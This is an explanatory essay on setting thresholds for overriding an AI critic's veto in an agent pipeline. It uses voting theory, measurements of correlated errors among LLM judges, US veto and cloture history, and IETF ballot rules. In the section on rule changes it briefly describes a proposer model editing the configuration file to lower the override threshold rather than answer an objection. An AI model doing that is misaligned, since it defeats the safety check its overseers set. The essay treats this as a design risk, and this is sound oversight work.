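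Buchanan and Tullock were concerned with consent, while an override panel tries to get a fact right. A unanimous rule can make the panel less accurate as well as slower, which is a further reason to avoid it. But their trade-off also applies to a pipeline, where the cost of deciding is what it costs to run the reviewers. Sending all 140 vetoes to a panel of four takes 560 reviews and reduces the expected loss from 95 to 41.7, which is worthwhile if a review costs less than about 0.095 units. Enlarging the panel to ten takes another 840 reviews and reduces the expected loss by a further 32.8 units, so each additional review has to cost less than about 0.039 units.

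The pipeline can reduce the expected loss by calling reviewers one at a time and stopping when the result is clear. Suppose it overrides a veto once approvals lead by three and upholds it once they trail by two. It then needs 4.1 votes per veto on average, almost the same as a fixed panel of four, but the expected loss drops to about 19. The pipeline uses fewer votes on easy cases and more on disputed ones.

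Goodin and List also note that an ordinary supermajority rule favours whichever option wins by default. Its designers must therefore justify both the choice of default and the strength of the bias. The threshold formula justifies both, since the veto is evidence of harm and wrongly passing a proposal is worse than wrongly blocking it. Where neither reason applies, an alternative is the symmetrical rule Goodin and List describe, which requires the same special majority for either option. Many votes then end without a decision, so the rule needs another way to settle them.

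### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Independent votes are hard to obtain from language models. Many models learn from similar data, and several reviewers may receive the same misleading document. To see how much this matters, suppose that with probability 0.3 the whole panel repeats one reviewer's answer, and that otherwise the reviewers vote independently. They are still right 80% of the time individually. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote for an override by n reviewers is then

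(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Reviewers, all in favour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio if independent | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| Ratio with shared answers | 4.0 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The ratio for a unanimous vote peaks at about 9.1 with three reviewers, so no panel size reaches the required 9.5. The evidence gets weaker with more than three reviewers. Ten independent reviewers would rarely all agree, even about a harmless proposal, so a 10–0 vote probably means that they repeated one answer. Its ratio is therefore not much higher than a single reviewer's ratio of 4.

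A 3–1 vote, by contrast, could not have come from copying. It retains its full ratio of 16 and is stronger evidence than 4–0. The losses change as follows:

| Votes needed to override | Loss if independent | Loss with shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never override | 95 | 95 |
| 2 of 3 | 103.5 | 132.1 |
| 3 of 3 | 53.6 | 97.2 |
| 3 of 4 | 41.7 | 88.9 |
| 4 of 4 | 57.5 | 100.0 |
| 6 of 10 | 8.8 | 65.9 |

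Both unanimous rules are now worse than never overriding. The 3-of-4 rule is still slightly better, but it has lost most of its advantage. With ten reviewers, upholding the veto after a 10–0 vote would reduce the loss from 65.9 to 41.8.

A rule that accepts nine approvals but rejects ten has a precedent in Talmudic law. A court of 23 needed at least 13 votes to convict, but a unanimous conviction led to a mistrial, according to *A Talmudic constrained voting majority rule* (Bar-El and Schwarz, 2021). Whether such a rule helps depends on how reviewers share errors. In Li and Hai's model, a common influence shifts all the reviewers by varying amounts. More approvals never count as weaker evidence if the reviewers are equally accurate and the influence is equally strong for good and bad proposals. But if the influence is stronger for bad proposals, unanimity can be a warning sign.

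For most pipelines, checking a unanimous vote in a different way makes more sense than rejecting it automatically. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate when such checks are worthwhile. In their model, nine workers normally err 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten a shared failure raises their error rate. If that rate rises to 80%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, and a verifier helps most by checking close votes. If it rises to 90%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24% of the time, checking close votes does worse than checking at random, and the best policy checks unanimous votes first. The calculations use synthetic votes, so they don't show which situation is more common.

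### How often language models err together

Recent measurements suggest that models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared up to 349 models, found that pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

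A critic that can only pass or block has only one way to be wrong about a proposal, so whether reviewers choose the same wrong option matters less than how often they err on the same proposals. Two studies measured this for models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels.

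Both studies use the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, to convert n judges into a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as that of the n actual judges.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
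| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's.

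Models from different companies still made many of the same errors. On Hossain and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, their majority vote was 68% accurate, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Combining strong and weak models in a panel of eleven made errors more independent, but the weaker models also made more of them. The panel beat the three frontier models on the second dataset, by 71.3% to 68.0%, and lost to them on the main test, by 91.5% to 93.3%.

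An effective number of votes can't simply replace the margin in the override formula. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Neither study tested vetoes of an agent's actions, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. Even so, the figures make it unsafe to assume without checking that votes are independent.

Li and Hai tested whether measuring the correlations leads to better thresholds. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, checking mathematical solutions, checking computer programs, and separating true answers from common misconceptions. They chose thresholds using half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. Averaged across panels and costs, the loss was 60.25 with a simple majority. It fell to 52.50 with a threshold based on the costs and error rates,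 and to 50.77 when the calculation also allowed for shared errors. About four fifths of the improvement came from using the costs and error rates alone. However, they only tested cost-weighted odds from 0.25 to 4, well below the 9.5 in the running example. Shared errors may have a larger effect when an override needs stronger evidence.

They also found that asking one model several times barely helps. The median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the loss by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 on Li and Hai's scale, which measures the correlation of an underlying score and is not comparable with the table above. In their simplified model, an infinitely large panel with that correlation and 80% individual accuracy would still reach the wrong majority verdict about 14% of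 the time. Its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 6, which is too low for an override.

### Errors shared with the proposer or the critic

Reviewers can also share blind spots with the model that wrote the proposal. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a series of checks that must all accept an answer. Independent checks would each add the same amount of evidence. When some errors are harder to detect than others, each check removes the easy ones, and the next check is more likely to miss those that remain. If the checks never catch a certain share of the model's errors, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that share, however many checks the answer passes.

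An override panel can reach a ratio of 9.5 only if fewer than about 10.6% of the harmful proposals the critic vetoed contain an error that every reviewer misses. If the loss from a wrongful pass is 1,000 units, the limit falls to about 0.2%. A designer who can't show that a panel meets such a limit has a good reason to make the critic's veto final. The five net votes calculated earlier wouldn't show this, since all five reviewers might miss the same error.

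Han recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding similar checks. Running tests on the code or checking the company's records can catch an error that every model misses when reading the proposal.

Reviewers who share the critic's errors create the opposite problem. The 95 harmless proposals in the example looked harmful to the critic, and they may look harmful to similar models too. Suppose the reviewers still reject 80% of the harmful proposals but approve only half of these harmless ones. The 3-of-4 rule then has an expected loss of 89.8 instead of 41.7, hardly better than never overriding. The calculation should therefore use the panel's accuracy on vetoed proposals, which may be well below its accuracy on all proposals. Measuring this requires a sample of vetoes for which the correct decision is reliably known, and the same sample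 can reveal which reviewers err on the same proposals.

### When reviewers vote strategically

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote for what they believe. A reviewer who knows the voting rule may have a reason to vote differently, even if everyone on the panel wants the same result.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied this problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction requires unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that the vote matters only if everyone else has found the defendant guilty. When many jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict becomes much weaker evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can convict more innocent defendants than a less demanding rule, and that enlarging the jury does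 not eliminate the error.

The running example shows the same effect. If a panel of twelve must be unanimous to override and every reviewer votes sincerely, it would release about one harmful proposal in 244 million. If the reviewers all respond to the rule in the same way, then in the stable outcome a reviewer who thinks a proposal is harmful still approves it 57% of the time, and the panel releases about one harmful proposal in 155. Its expected loss falls from 88 to 68 because it also releases many more harmless proposals. But requiring only 7 of 12 votes, with everyone voting sincerely, would reduce the loss to about 5.

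When reviewers are equally accurate, the right threshold removes the incentive to vote insincerely. Under the 3-of-4 rule, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other three split 2–1 in favour. If the reviewer believes the proposal is harmful, the evidence is 2–2, which is too weak for an override, so the reviewer should vote against. If the reviewer believes it is harmless, the evidence is 3–1, which is enough, so the reviewer should approve. Under the 4-of-4 rule, a doubtful reviewer's vote matters only if the other three approve. The evidence is then 3–1 even after counting the doubt, so the reviewer has a reason to approve despite the doubt.

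Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove that sincere voting under a qualified majority rule is rational only if no other qualified majority rule would do better. Even then, less accurate members may do better to vote the same way every time and leave the decision to the others. But their 2007 paper shows that the best number of required votes is the same whether members vote sincerely, strategically or in a mixture of the two. A designer can therefore calculate the threshold without predicting how reviewers will respond to it. The result assumes that members share a goal and hold simple yes-or-no opinions. It can fail if they have degrees of confidence and can choose how sure to be before voting yes.

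Peter Coughlan defended unanimity in a reply published in 2000. He pointed out that real juries deliberate, and that a hung jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a doubtful juror's vote can matter when the others want to acquit as well as when they want to convict, so the juror has less reason to ignore the doubt. A preliminary show of hands also lets jurors with similar aims share their views before the binding vote. Coughlan found that under these conditions sincere voting can be rational and unanimity can work well. Bar-El and Schwarz calculate that the Talmudic rule, which changes the procedure differently, convicts fewer innocent people than either Feddersen and Pesendorfer's or Coughlan's analysis implies, but acquits slightly more guilty ones.

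Strategic voting is easier to prevent in a pipeline than in a jury, because an AI reviewer that sees only the proposal can't adapt its vote to a rule it doesn't know. If AI reviewers deliberate as jurors do, they may start repeating the same mistake after reading one another's verdicts. The pipeline should therefore record each reviewer's verdict before any discussion and calculate the margin from those initial votes.

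## Overriding a veto by vote

Legislatures have voted on vetoes for more than two centuries, so they have the longest record of how override rules work. Under the United States Constitution, a bill that passes the House and Senate goes to the president, who can sign it or return it with written objections. A returned bill becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote for it again. An override therefore usually needs more support than the bill needed the first time.

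The chamber where the bill began votes first. If the vote falls short of two thirds, the other chamber does not vote, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s Veto Powers*. The president can also stop a bill by leaving it unsigned when Congress has adjourned. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto" and has to pass a new bill instead.

### How often Congress overrides a president

India TV's *US midterm elections 2026* reports 2,599 vetoes since 1789, of which Congress has overridden 112, or about 4%. But 1,066 of the vetoes were pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. Congress overrode 7.3% of the other 1,533. The Congressional Research Service (2019) found almost the same share and noted that the large number of vetoes before 1961 lowers it. Grover Cleveland and Franklin Roosevelt issued 718 regular vetoes between them, and Congress overrode 16. Since 1961, it has overridden 39 of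 268, or about 15%.

These averages hide large differences between presidents. Congress overrode 15 of the 21 regular vetoes by Andrew Johnson, who was at odds with it after the Civil War, but only 9 of Roosevelt's 372. Both presidents faced the same two-thirds rule, so how hard a threshold is to reach depends on who is voting as well as on the fraction.

The most recent override attempts show that votes can change for reasons unrelated to the proposal. On 29 December 2025, President Donald Trump vetoed two bills. One would have reduced what Colorado communities pay for a drinking-water pipeline, and the other would have added part of Everglades National Park to the land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe. According to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*, a list of his vetoes, both bills had passed each chamber by voice vote or unanimous consent, so individual votes were not counted.

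On 8 January 2026, the House failed to reach the two thirds needed to override Trump's vetoes of a Colorado bill and a Florida bill. The Colorado bill received 248 votes, from all 213 Democrats and 35 Republicans, and fell more than 30 votes short. The Florida bill received 236 votes, with 188 against, and fell 47 short (Barron, 2026, *House Fails to Override Trump Vetoes of Colo., Fla. Projects*).

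The president's veto messages cited reasons including the cost to federal taxpayers, but many Republicans seem to have voted to sustain the vetoes for other reasons. AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* reported that they chose to avoid a fight with the president in an election year over bills of little national significance. The Colorado bill's sponsor said that some colleagues "don't want to go against the president". The Constitution requires override votes to be recorded by name, so members could no longer support the bills anonymously. The Speaker told AP that party leaders were not instructing members how to vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026) reported that leaders had rounded up enough Republicans to sustain the vetoes. Either way, the result is weak evidence about the merits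 of the two projects.

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, but fell short of the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto at full attendance. Trump has said he expects his vetoes to lead to deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’*.

### Why a weaker veto may be used more

A reviewer may be more effective if its veto can be overridden. Alexander Hamilton made this argument about the president in Federalist No. 73 (1788), one of a series of essays in favour of ratifying the Constitution. He wrote that an absolute veto is harsher and more likely to give offence than a set of objections that the legislature can accept or reject. A president would therefore hesitate to use an absolute veto, but would be readier to use one that Congress could override. Hamilton gave the example of the British monarch, who had an absolute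 veto but had long since stopped using it.

Hamilton's reason concerns political relationships, but a reviewer that weighs expected losses has a similar reason to veto more often when someone else can correct its mistakes. In the running example, a critic whose veto is final should block a proposal when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 21. Suppose the panel of four described earlier, which needs three votes to override, considers every veto. It releases 82% of harmless proposals and 3% of harmful ones, so a mistaken veto loses only 0.18 units on average, while a correct one still prevents 97% of the harm. If we ignore the cost of running the panel, the critic should block whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 109.

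The additional vetoes fall on proposals that are more likely to be harmless, so each veto becomes weaker evidence of harm. A threshold calculated for a critic with a final veto may then be too strict.

An AI critic that doesn't know the override rule won't adapt in this way. But Hamilton's argument may still apply to its designers, who can make the critic stricter with less risk if a panel will catch many of its mistakes.

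### The legislator who decides an override

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel showed how an override rule determines which legislator's support matters most.

Suppose 15 legislators must decide how much to spend on a project. The first wants to spend $10 million, the second $20 million, and so on up to $150 million. Current spending is $65 million. Each legislator supports a bill if its amount is at least as close to their own figure as current spending is. The president wants $20 million and will veto any increase.

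The eighth legislator is the median and wants $80 million. Seven colleagues want less and seven want more. If a simple majority can override, the eight who want at least $80 million can pass a bill for that amount and pass it again after the veto.

A three-fifths rule requires nine votes, so the majority also needs the legislator who wants $70 million. A bill for more than $75 million would lose that vote, because it would be further from $70 million than the current $65 million is. A two-thirds rule requires ten votes, including that of the legislator who wants $60 million. That legislator prefers current spending to any increase, so spending stays at $65 million.

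| Override rule | Votes needed | What the deciding legislator wants | Resulting spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 of 15 | $80 million | $80 million |
| Three fifths | 9 of 15 | $70 million | $75 million |
| Two thirds | 10 of 15 | $60 million | $65 million (no change) |

Krehbiel calls the deciding legislator the veto pivot. As the threshold rises, the pivot moves away from the median and towards the president, so the legislature has to give up more to win the pivot's vote.

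These legislators want different amounts, and none of them is mistaken about the facts. The threshold determines whose preferences the bill must satisfy. A panel reviewing an AI critic's veto has to settle a question of fact, so a threshold chosen to balance competing interests is a poor guide to what the panel's should be.

### Bills change before anyone vetoes them

Counting overrides is a poor way to measure a veto's strength, as the example also shows. Under the three-fifths rule, a majority that understands the situation will pass a bill for $75 million from the start. The president gains nothing by vetoing it, because nine legislators would override. No veto or override is then recorded, although the prospect of a veto reduced spending by $5 million. Under the two-thirds rule, the majority may not bother to pass a bill at all.

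Charles Cameron developed this point in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) summarizes his work as showing that vetoes that survive never occur when each side knows exactly what the other will accept. Vetoes occur because Congress is unsure what the president will accept. A president can also use vetoes to build a reputation for toughness and win concessions on later bills.

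A low override rate may mean that Congress drops most bills it could not pass over a veto, or changes them first, so a low rate doesn't show that the veto is weak or unused. The House clerk's summary *Presidential Vetoes* similarly describes how a veto threat alone can change a bill long before it reaches the president. The vetoes of December 2025 fit Cameron's account. The White House had issued no threats before the bills passed, AP reported, so the sponsors had no warning that would have let them negotiate changes.

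A similar process can occur in an AI pipeline if the proposer sees earlier refusals or if its developers train it on the critic's verdicts. The proposer may stop suggesting harmful actions, as intended, but it may also stop suggesting useful actions that resemble ones the critic blocked. Both changes reduce the number of vetoes, so developers cannot use a log of vetoes to tell which has occurred. Both also change the mix of proposals that the critic blocks. The 45 harmful and 95 harmless vetoes in the running example come from one proposer at one time, so a threshold based on them may be wrong after the proposer has adapted.

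### What the American states show

If legislatures adjust their bills to avoid vetoes, the effect of an override rule should appear in the laws they pass. Congress has always had the same rule, so it offers no comparison, but the states' rules differ. McGrath and colleagues count six states where a simple majority can override the governor, seven that require three fifths, and 37 that require two thirds. National rules also vary, from a simple majority in Brazil, Colombia and Peru to two thirds in Argentina, Chile and Mexico.

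McGrath and colleagues studied state budgets for the fiscal years 1987 to 2011. Each year, a governor proposes a budget and the legislature enacts one, which the governor can usually veto. The researchers measured the gap between the proposed and enacted totals in dollars per resident, adjusted for inflation. A small gap means the governor got roughly what he or she asked for. They left out Alaska, Nebraska, Wyoming and Maryland, mostly because their budgets work differently, and controlled for factors like the state's economy, the parties in power and the previous year's gap.

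The table shows how much smaller the gap was than in states where a simple majority can override.

| Override rule | Basic controls | Same, adding states that need a supermajority to pass a budget | Additional controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any supermajority | $24 | $20 | $33 |
| Two thirds | $25 | $19 | $34 |
| Three fifths | $2 | $0 | $11 |

Budgets in states with a supermajority rule were $20 to $33 per resident closer to the governor's request, or roughly 1–3% of the average budget. McGrath and colleagues estimate that a supermajority rule would have brought the budget $96–158 million closer to the governor's request in Alabama, which had 4.8 million people and a simple-majority rule. The effect of a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual items, was not clearly different from zero.

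The evidence for three fifths is much weaker. None of the three-fifths estimates was statistically significant, and tests comparing three fifths with two thirds gave p-values of 0.09 to 0.18, so the difference could be due to chance. McGrath and colleagues point out that few states use three fifths and that some of these also need a supermajority to pass a budget. They also argue that the averages understate the effect, because the override rule should matter only when the governor's preferences lie outside the range between the median legislator and the veto pivot. The estimated effects of both rules were larger when they looked only at states where this range was narrow.

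Governors might also ask for less than they want when they expect the legislature to add money, which would make the gap a misleading measure. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each request from the state's population, the governor's year in office and whether it was the governor's first term. The effect was still $24–35 per resident. But only population predicted the size of requests, and the method works only if population affects the governor's success only through the requests, which the researchers could not test directly.

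The comparison is mainly between states, since they rarely change their override rules. States with a tradition of strong governors may differ in ways that the controls don't capture, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They grouped the data by governor to calculate the statistical uncertainty, but the override rule belongs to the state, and only six states have the simple-majority rule. The true uncertainty may therefore be larger than they report.

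Even with these limits, the study supports the prediction that a higher threshold gives a veto holder more influence, whether or not they use the veto. It doesn't show whether the resulting budgets were better. Raising the threshold in a pipeline should likewise give the critic more influence, but a designer would need separate evidence that this influence prevents harm.

### Members elected and members voting

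An override rule must also specify which members the fraction is based on. In Congress, an override takes two thirds of the members who vote, provided a quorum is present. The Supreme Court confirmed this reading in *Missouri Pacific Railway Co. v. Kansas* (1919). A quorum of the House is 218 members, so 146 votes could override a veto if only 218 members voted, while 290 would be needed if all 435 did. Some states instead count all the members elected, so an absent member has the same effect as one who votes to sustain the veto.

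McGrath and colleagues consider the distinction minor because nearly all state legislators vote. In the House vote on the Florida bill, 424 members voted, so an override required 283 votes. Counting every seat would have raised the requirement to 290 without changing the result.

Whether the threshold is a share of the whole panel or only of the verdicts received can matter more in a pipeline, where reviewers may time out or return an answer that the software cannot read. Suppose a panel of nine needs two thirds to override and three reviewers return errors. Four approvals are enough if the rule counts only the verdicts received, but all six remaining reviewers must approve if it counts the whole panel.

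The first version works well if errors are random. A 4–2 vote has a margin of two, which meets the threshold in the running example when votes are independent. But reviewers may fail more often on long or unusual proposals, which may also be more dangerous. In that case, the missing reviews are worth rerunning.

### Three procedures for one blocked document

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, gives individual reviewers a veto and provides ways to override it. Its area directors, who each oversee a technical field, review documents together as the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). The IESG's ballot rules (2025) contain three procedures.

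Under the normal procedure, a director can vote "Yes" or "No Objection", or block the document with a DISCUSS. A proposed standard needs at least one Yes, no DISCUSS, and a Yes or No Objection from two thirds of the directors who don't have a conflict of interest. The director must explain the objection when casting a DISCUSS and can withdraw the DISCUSS once the document's authors have fixed the problem. A director who still disagrees but doesn't want to block the document can switch to "Abstain".

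The second procedure applies when the document returns to a second meeting with only one DISCUSS against it. If the document otherwise has enough support and no other director supports the objection, the group approves it. The IESG adopted this rule in late 2008, according to an IETF wiki page. A second director can prevent this approval by commenting in support of the objection, without casting another DISCUSS, as long as that director has not voted Yes.

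The chair can call the third procedure, the alternate ballot, if the group is deadlocked. Every director without a conflict of interest must read the document by a set date and then vote Yes or No. Approval requires Yes votes from two thirds of these directors and no more than two No votes. A document that fails goes back to its working group or author.

| Procedure | When it applies | Objectors needed to block |
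|---|---|---|
| Normal | First review | 1 |
| Single DISCUSS | Second meeting, with one DISCUSS remaining | 2 |
| Alternate ballot | Deadlock, if the chair calls it | 3, or too few Yes votes |

Each step requires more people to object before a document stays blocked. In the alternate ballot, the limit on No votes usually matters more than the two-thirds requirement. With 15 eligible directors, a 12–3 vote fails although 80% voted Yes, while a 10–2 vote passes if the other three don't vote. Yet if reviewers are equally accurate, the 12–3 vote is slightly stronger support for the document, because its margin is nine votes rather than eight. The limit makes more sense if objections tend to come from specialists whose judgement should count for more than one vote each.

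The group rarely uses either fallback. An IETF log records only one departure from the normal procedure since 2015, in November 2017, when the group used the single-DISCUSS rule to decide on a draft. Cameron's reasoning suggests that fallbacks are rare because a director who knows that an unsupported objection will fail at the next meeting has a reason to settle or abstain first. But the fallback rules may have little effect if most objections are easy to fix. The log records only the procedures used, so it can't show which explanation is right.

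### Requiring a second reviewer to support a veto

An AI pipeline could adopt the IETF's second procedure directly. The critic's first veto would send the proposal back for revision. Other reviewers would examine the revised version only if the critic vetoed it too, and that second veto would stand only if at least one of them also objected.

The effect of requiring a critic to find one supporter for a veto depends on how many reviewers could provide that support. The veto is overridden only if none of them supports it, so the rule amounts to requiring a unanimous vote to override. The table applies the rule to the 140 vetoes in the running example, with independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time.

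| Other reviewers | Harmless proposals released (of 95) | Harmful proposals released (of 45) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (veto is final) | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 9.0 | 199 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 1.8 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 0.4 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 31.1 | 0.01 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0.00 | 84.8 |

With one other reviewer, the rule does more than twice as much harm as a final veto, because that reviewer misses a fifth of the harmful proposals that the critic caught and each miss adds 20 units of loss. The rule works best with three other reviewers, and a larger panel should require more of them to support the veto. For example, requiring two supporters out of four other reviewers is the same as the earlier 3-of-4 rule, which has a loss of 41.7.

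The figures also depend on the assumption that every reviewer examines the proposal. In the IETF's normal procedure, "No Objection" can mean that a director has no expertise in the subject or trusts the colleague who sponsored the document. Silence from such a director is weak evidence of whether the objection is right. If each of the three other reviewers examines the proposal only half the time and otherwise raises no objection, the rule releases 9.7 harmful proposals instead of 0.4, and the expected loss rises from 53.6 to 220.

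The alternate ballot avoids this problem by requiring every director to read the document. A pipeline can do the same by requiring an explicit verdict from each reviewer.

The pipeline should also record each reviewer's own verdict before showing it the critic's objection. A second reviewer may then refuse the proposal for a different reason. Under the IETF's rules, this would be another DISCUSS, so the single-DISCUSS procedure would not apply. A pipeline should probably treat a second refusal the same way, since two separate reasons to refuse are at least as worrying as one.

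A lone objector may have information that the others lack. A critic with access to customer records may know that a refund has already gone out, while three reviewers who see only the conversation find nothing wrong. Their approvals would be poor grounds for overriding the critic. The pipeline can give the reviewers the same records, or exempt a veto from the override rule when a program has confirmed its evidence. A second supporter is more useful for objections that depend on judgement.

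### What does not carry over from legislatures

Much of what makes a two-thirds vote difficult in Congress, most clearly political parties, has no equivalent in a pipeline. Members often vote with their party even when they have no strong view on the bill, so the president's party can usually sustain a veto if it holds more than a third of the seats in either chamber. Models may still vote alike because they share errors.

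Elections affect both who votes on an override and how they vote. The election that brought in Johnson's opponents gave them the two-thirds majority needed for overrides, and the Republicans who voted in January 2026 had to face voters later that year. AI reviewers have no voters to satisfy, but their panel changes when an operator replaces or updates a model, which can make the same threshold much easier or harder to reach. Legislatures accept such shifts after an election, but an operator can recalculate the threshold when the panel changes.

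Only some kinds of political bargaining are appropriate for a critic. A president can accept one bill in return for changes to another, and legislators can trade votes on projects that matter to their districts. A critic would be failing at its job if it approved a dangerous action because the proposer had given way on a different one. But it is still useful for the proposer to revise a proposal to meet an objection, because the revision can remove the source of the harm. The critic should judge the revised proposal on its merits, without giving the proposer credit for past concessions.

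A supermajority rule protects a minority of voters, and AI reviewers don't need that protection. But if a pipeline's decisions affect groups of people with conflicting interests, those people may have good reasons to want a veto or a supermajority rule. They would need to hold that power themselves, because a vote among models can't give their consent for them.

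## Ending an objection that works by delay

Opponents can block a proposal without vetoing it by prolonging the discussion, if the group must finish discussing it before deciding and nobody can force the discussion to end. In the United States Senate, this tactic is called a filibuster. It can keep a bill from reaching a vote even when the bill's supporters outnumber its opponents.

A reviewer who only delays has issued no verdict to override. Supporters only need a way to reach the decision, and a time limit can provide one without anyone judging the objection. But if ending the discussion takes more support than approving the proposal, opponents who can keep the discussion open have a veto in practice.

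The same thing can happen in an AI pipeline when a critic keeps returning a proposal for revision. The critic never formally rejects the proposal, but the proposal never runs, and each round uses more model calls.

### How the Senate ends a debate

Cloture, the Senate's procedure for ending debate, takes several days under Rule XXII. Sixteen senators start it by presenting a motion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. The Senate usually votes on the second day of session after that, so a motion presented on Monday comes to a vote on Wednesday. To pass, the motion needs the votes of three fifths of all senators "duly chosen and sworn", according to the *United States Senate Manual, 110th Congress*. That is normally 60 votes, however many senators attend.

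After a successful vote to end debate, the U.S. Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the bill, including time for roll calls. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* then require a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. A senator can therefore vote to end debate and still vote against the bill.

*Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (Davis, 2015) describes a faster process the Senate can use when both parties support it. If the sixteen signatures on a motion to take up a bill include both party leaders and seven more senators from each side, the Senate can vote the next day and skip the 30 hours.

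### A supermajority rule that a simple majority can change

The Senate changed its cloture threshold by amending the written rule in 1917 and 1975. Since 2013, simple majorities have also changed the threshold by changing how the Senate applies the rule.

| Year | Change | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Two thirds of the senators voting can end debate | Written rule |
| 1975 | Three fifths of all senators can end debate on most matters | Written rule |
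| 2013 | A simple majority can end debate on most nominees | New precedent |
| 2017 | A simple majority can end debate on Supreme Court nominees | New precedent |
| 2025 | The Senate can confirm many lower-level nominees in one vote | New precedent |

The Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975* (2016) analyses the two decades of attempts that preceded the 1975 change. The change was smaller than it looks, because the old rule required two thirds of the senators voting. That is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, but if only 90 do it is 60, the number the new rule requires.

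Rule XXII is hard to change formally, because ending debate on a change to the rules takes two thirds of the senators voting. In 2013, the Democratic majority avoided this requirement. A senator claimed that a simple majority could end debate on a nominee, and the presiding officer rejected the claim because it contradicted the written rule. A simple majority then voted to reverse the presiding officer, and that vote set a precedent for later rulings. Senators call this method the nuclear option. Republicans used it in 2017 and 2025.

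Reviewers can get around an override threshold if they have enough votes to lower it. Suppose a panel of three reviewers must be unanimous to override a critic, but any two of them can change the requirement to two out of three. Two reviewers who want an override can change the rule and then outvote the third, so the panel in effect has a two-out-of-three rule. In the running example, replacing unanimity with that rule raises the expected loss from 53.6 to 103.5.

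To keep people from getting around an objection by changing the rule, a designer can require at least as much support for a rule change as for an override. Changes should also apply only to later proposals, since people often want to change a rule when it blocks something they support. In a pipeline, anyone who can edit a configuration file may be able to change the rule. If the proposer can edit the file that contains the override threshold, it can lower the threshold instead of answering the objection.

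### Why the 60-vote rule survived 2026

In 2026, President Trump wanted the Senate to pass the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter ID and proof of citizenship. The House had already passed it, but too few Democrats supported it to reach 60 votes in the Senate. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) describes how Trump urged Republicans to abolish the filibuster and pass the bill on their own. The majority leader, John Thune, replied that this would take 51 votes and he didn't have them.

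In July, the White House press secretary said that Trump's patience was running out. Thune answered that she or somebody else should "get on the phone and get the votes" (Alic and Lim, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling*, 2026). Senate Republicans ended an overnight standoff in August without passing the bill, according to Scripps News' *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026). In November, Thune said that Republicans had put several versions to a vote, but could neither overcome Democratic opposition nor find enough Republican support to change the rules (Townhall, *John Thune Blames Influencers for Causing the Collapse*, 2026).

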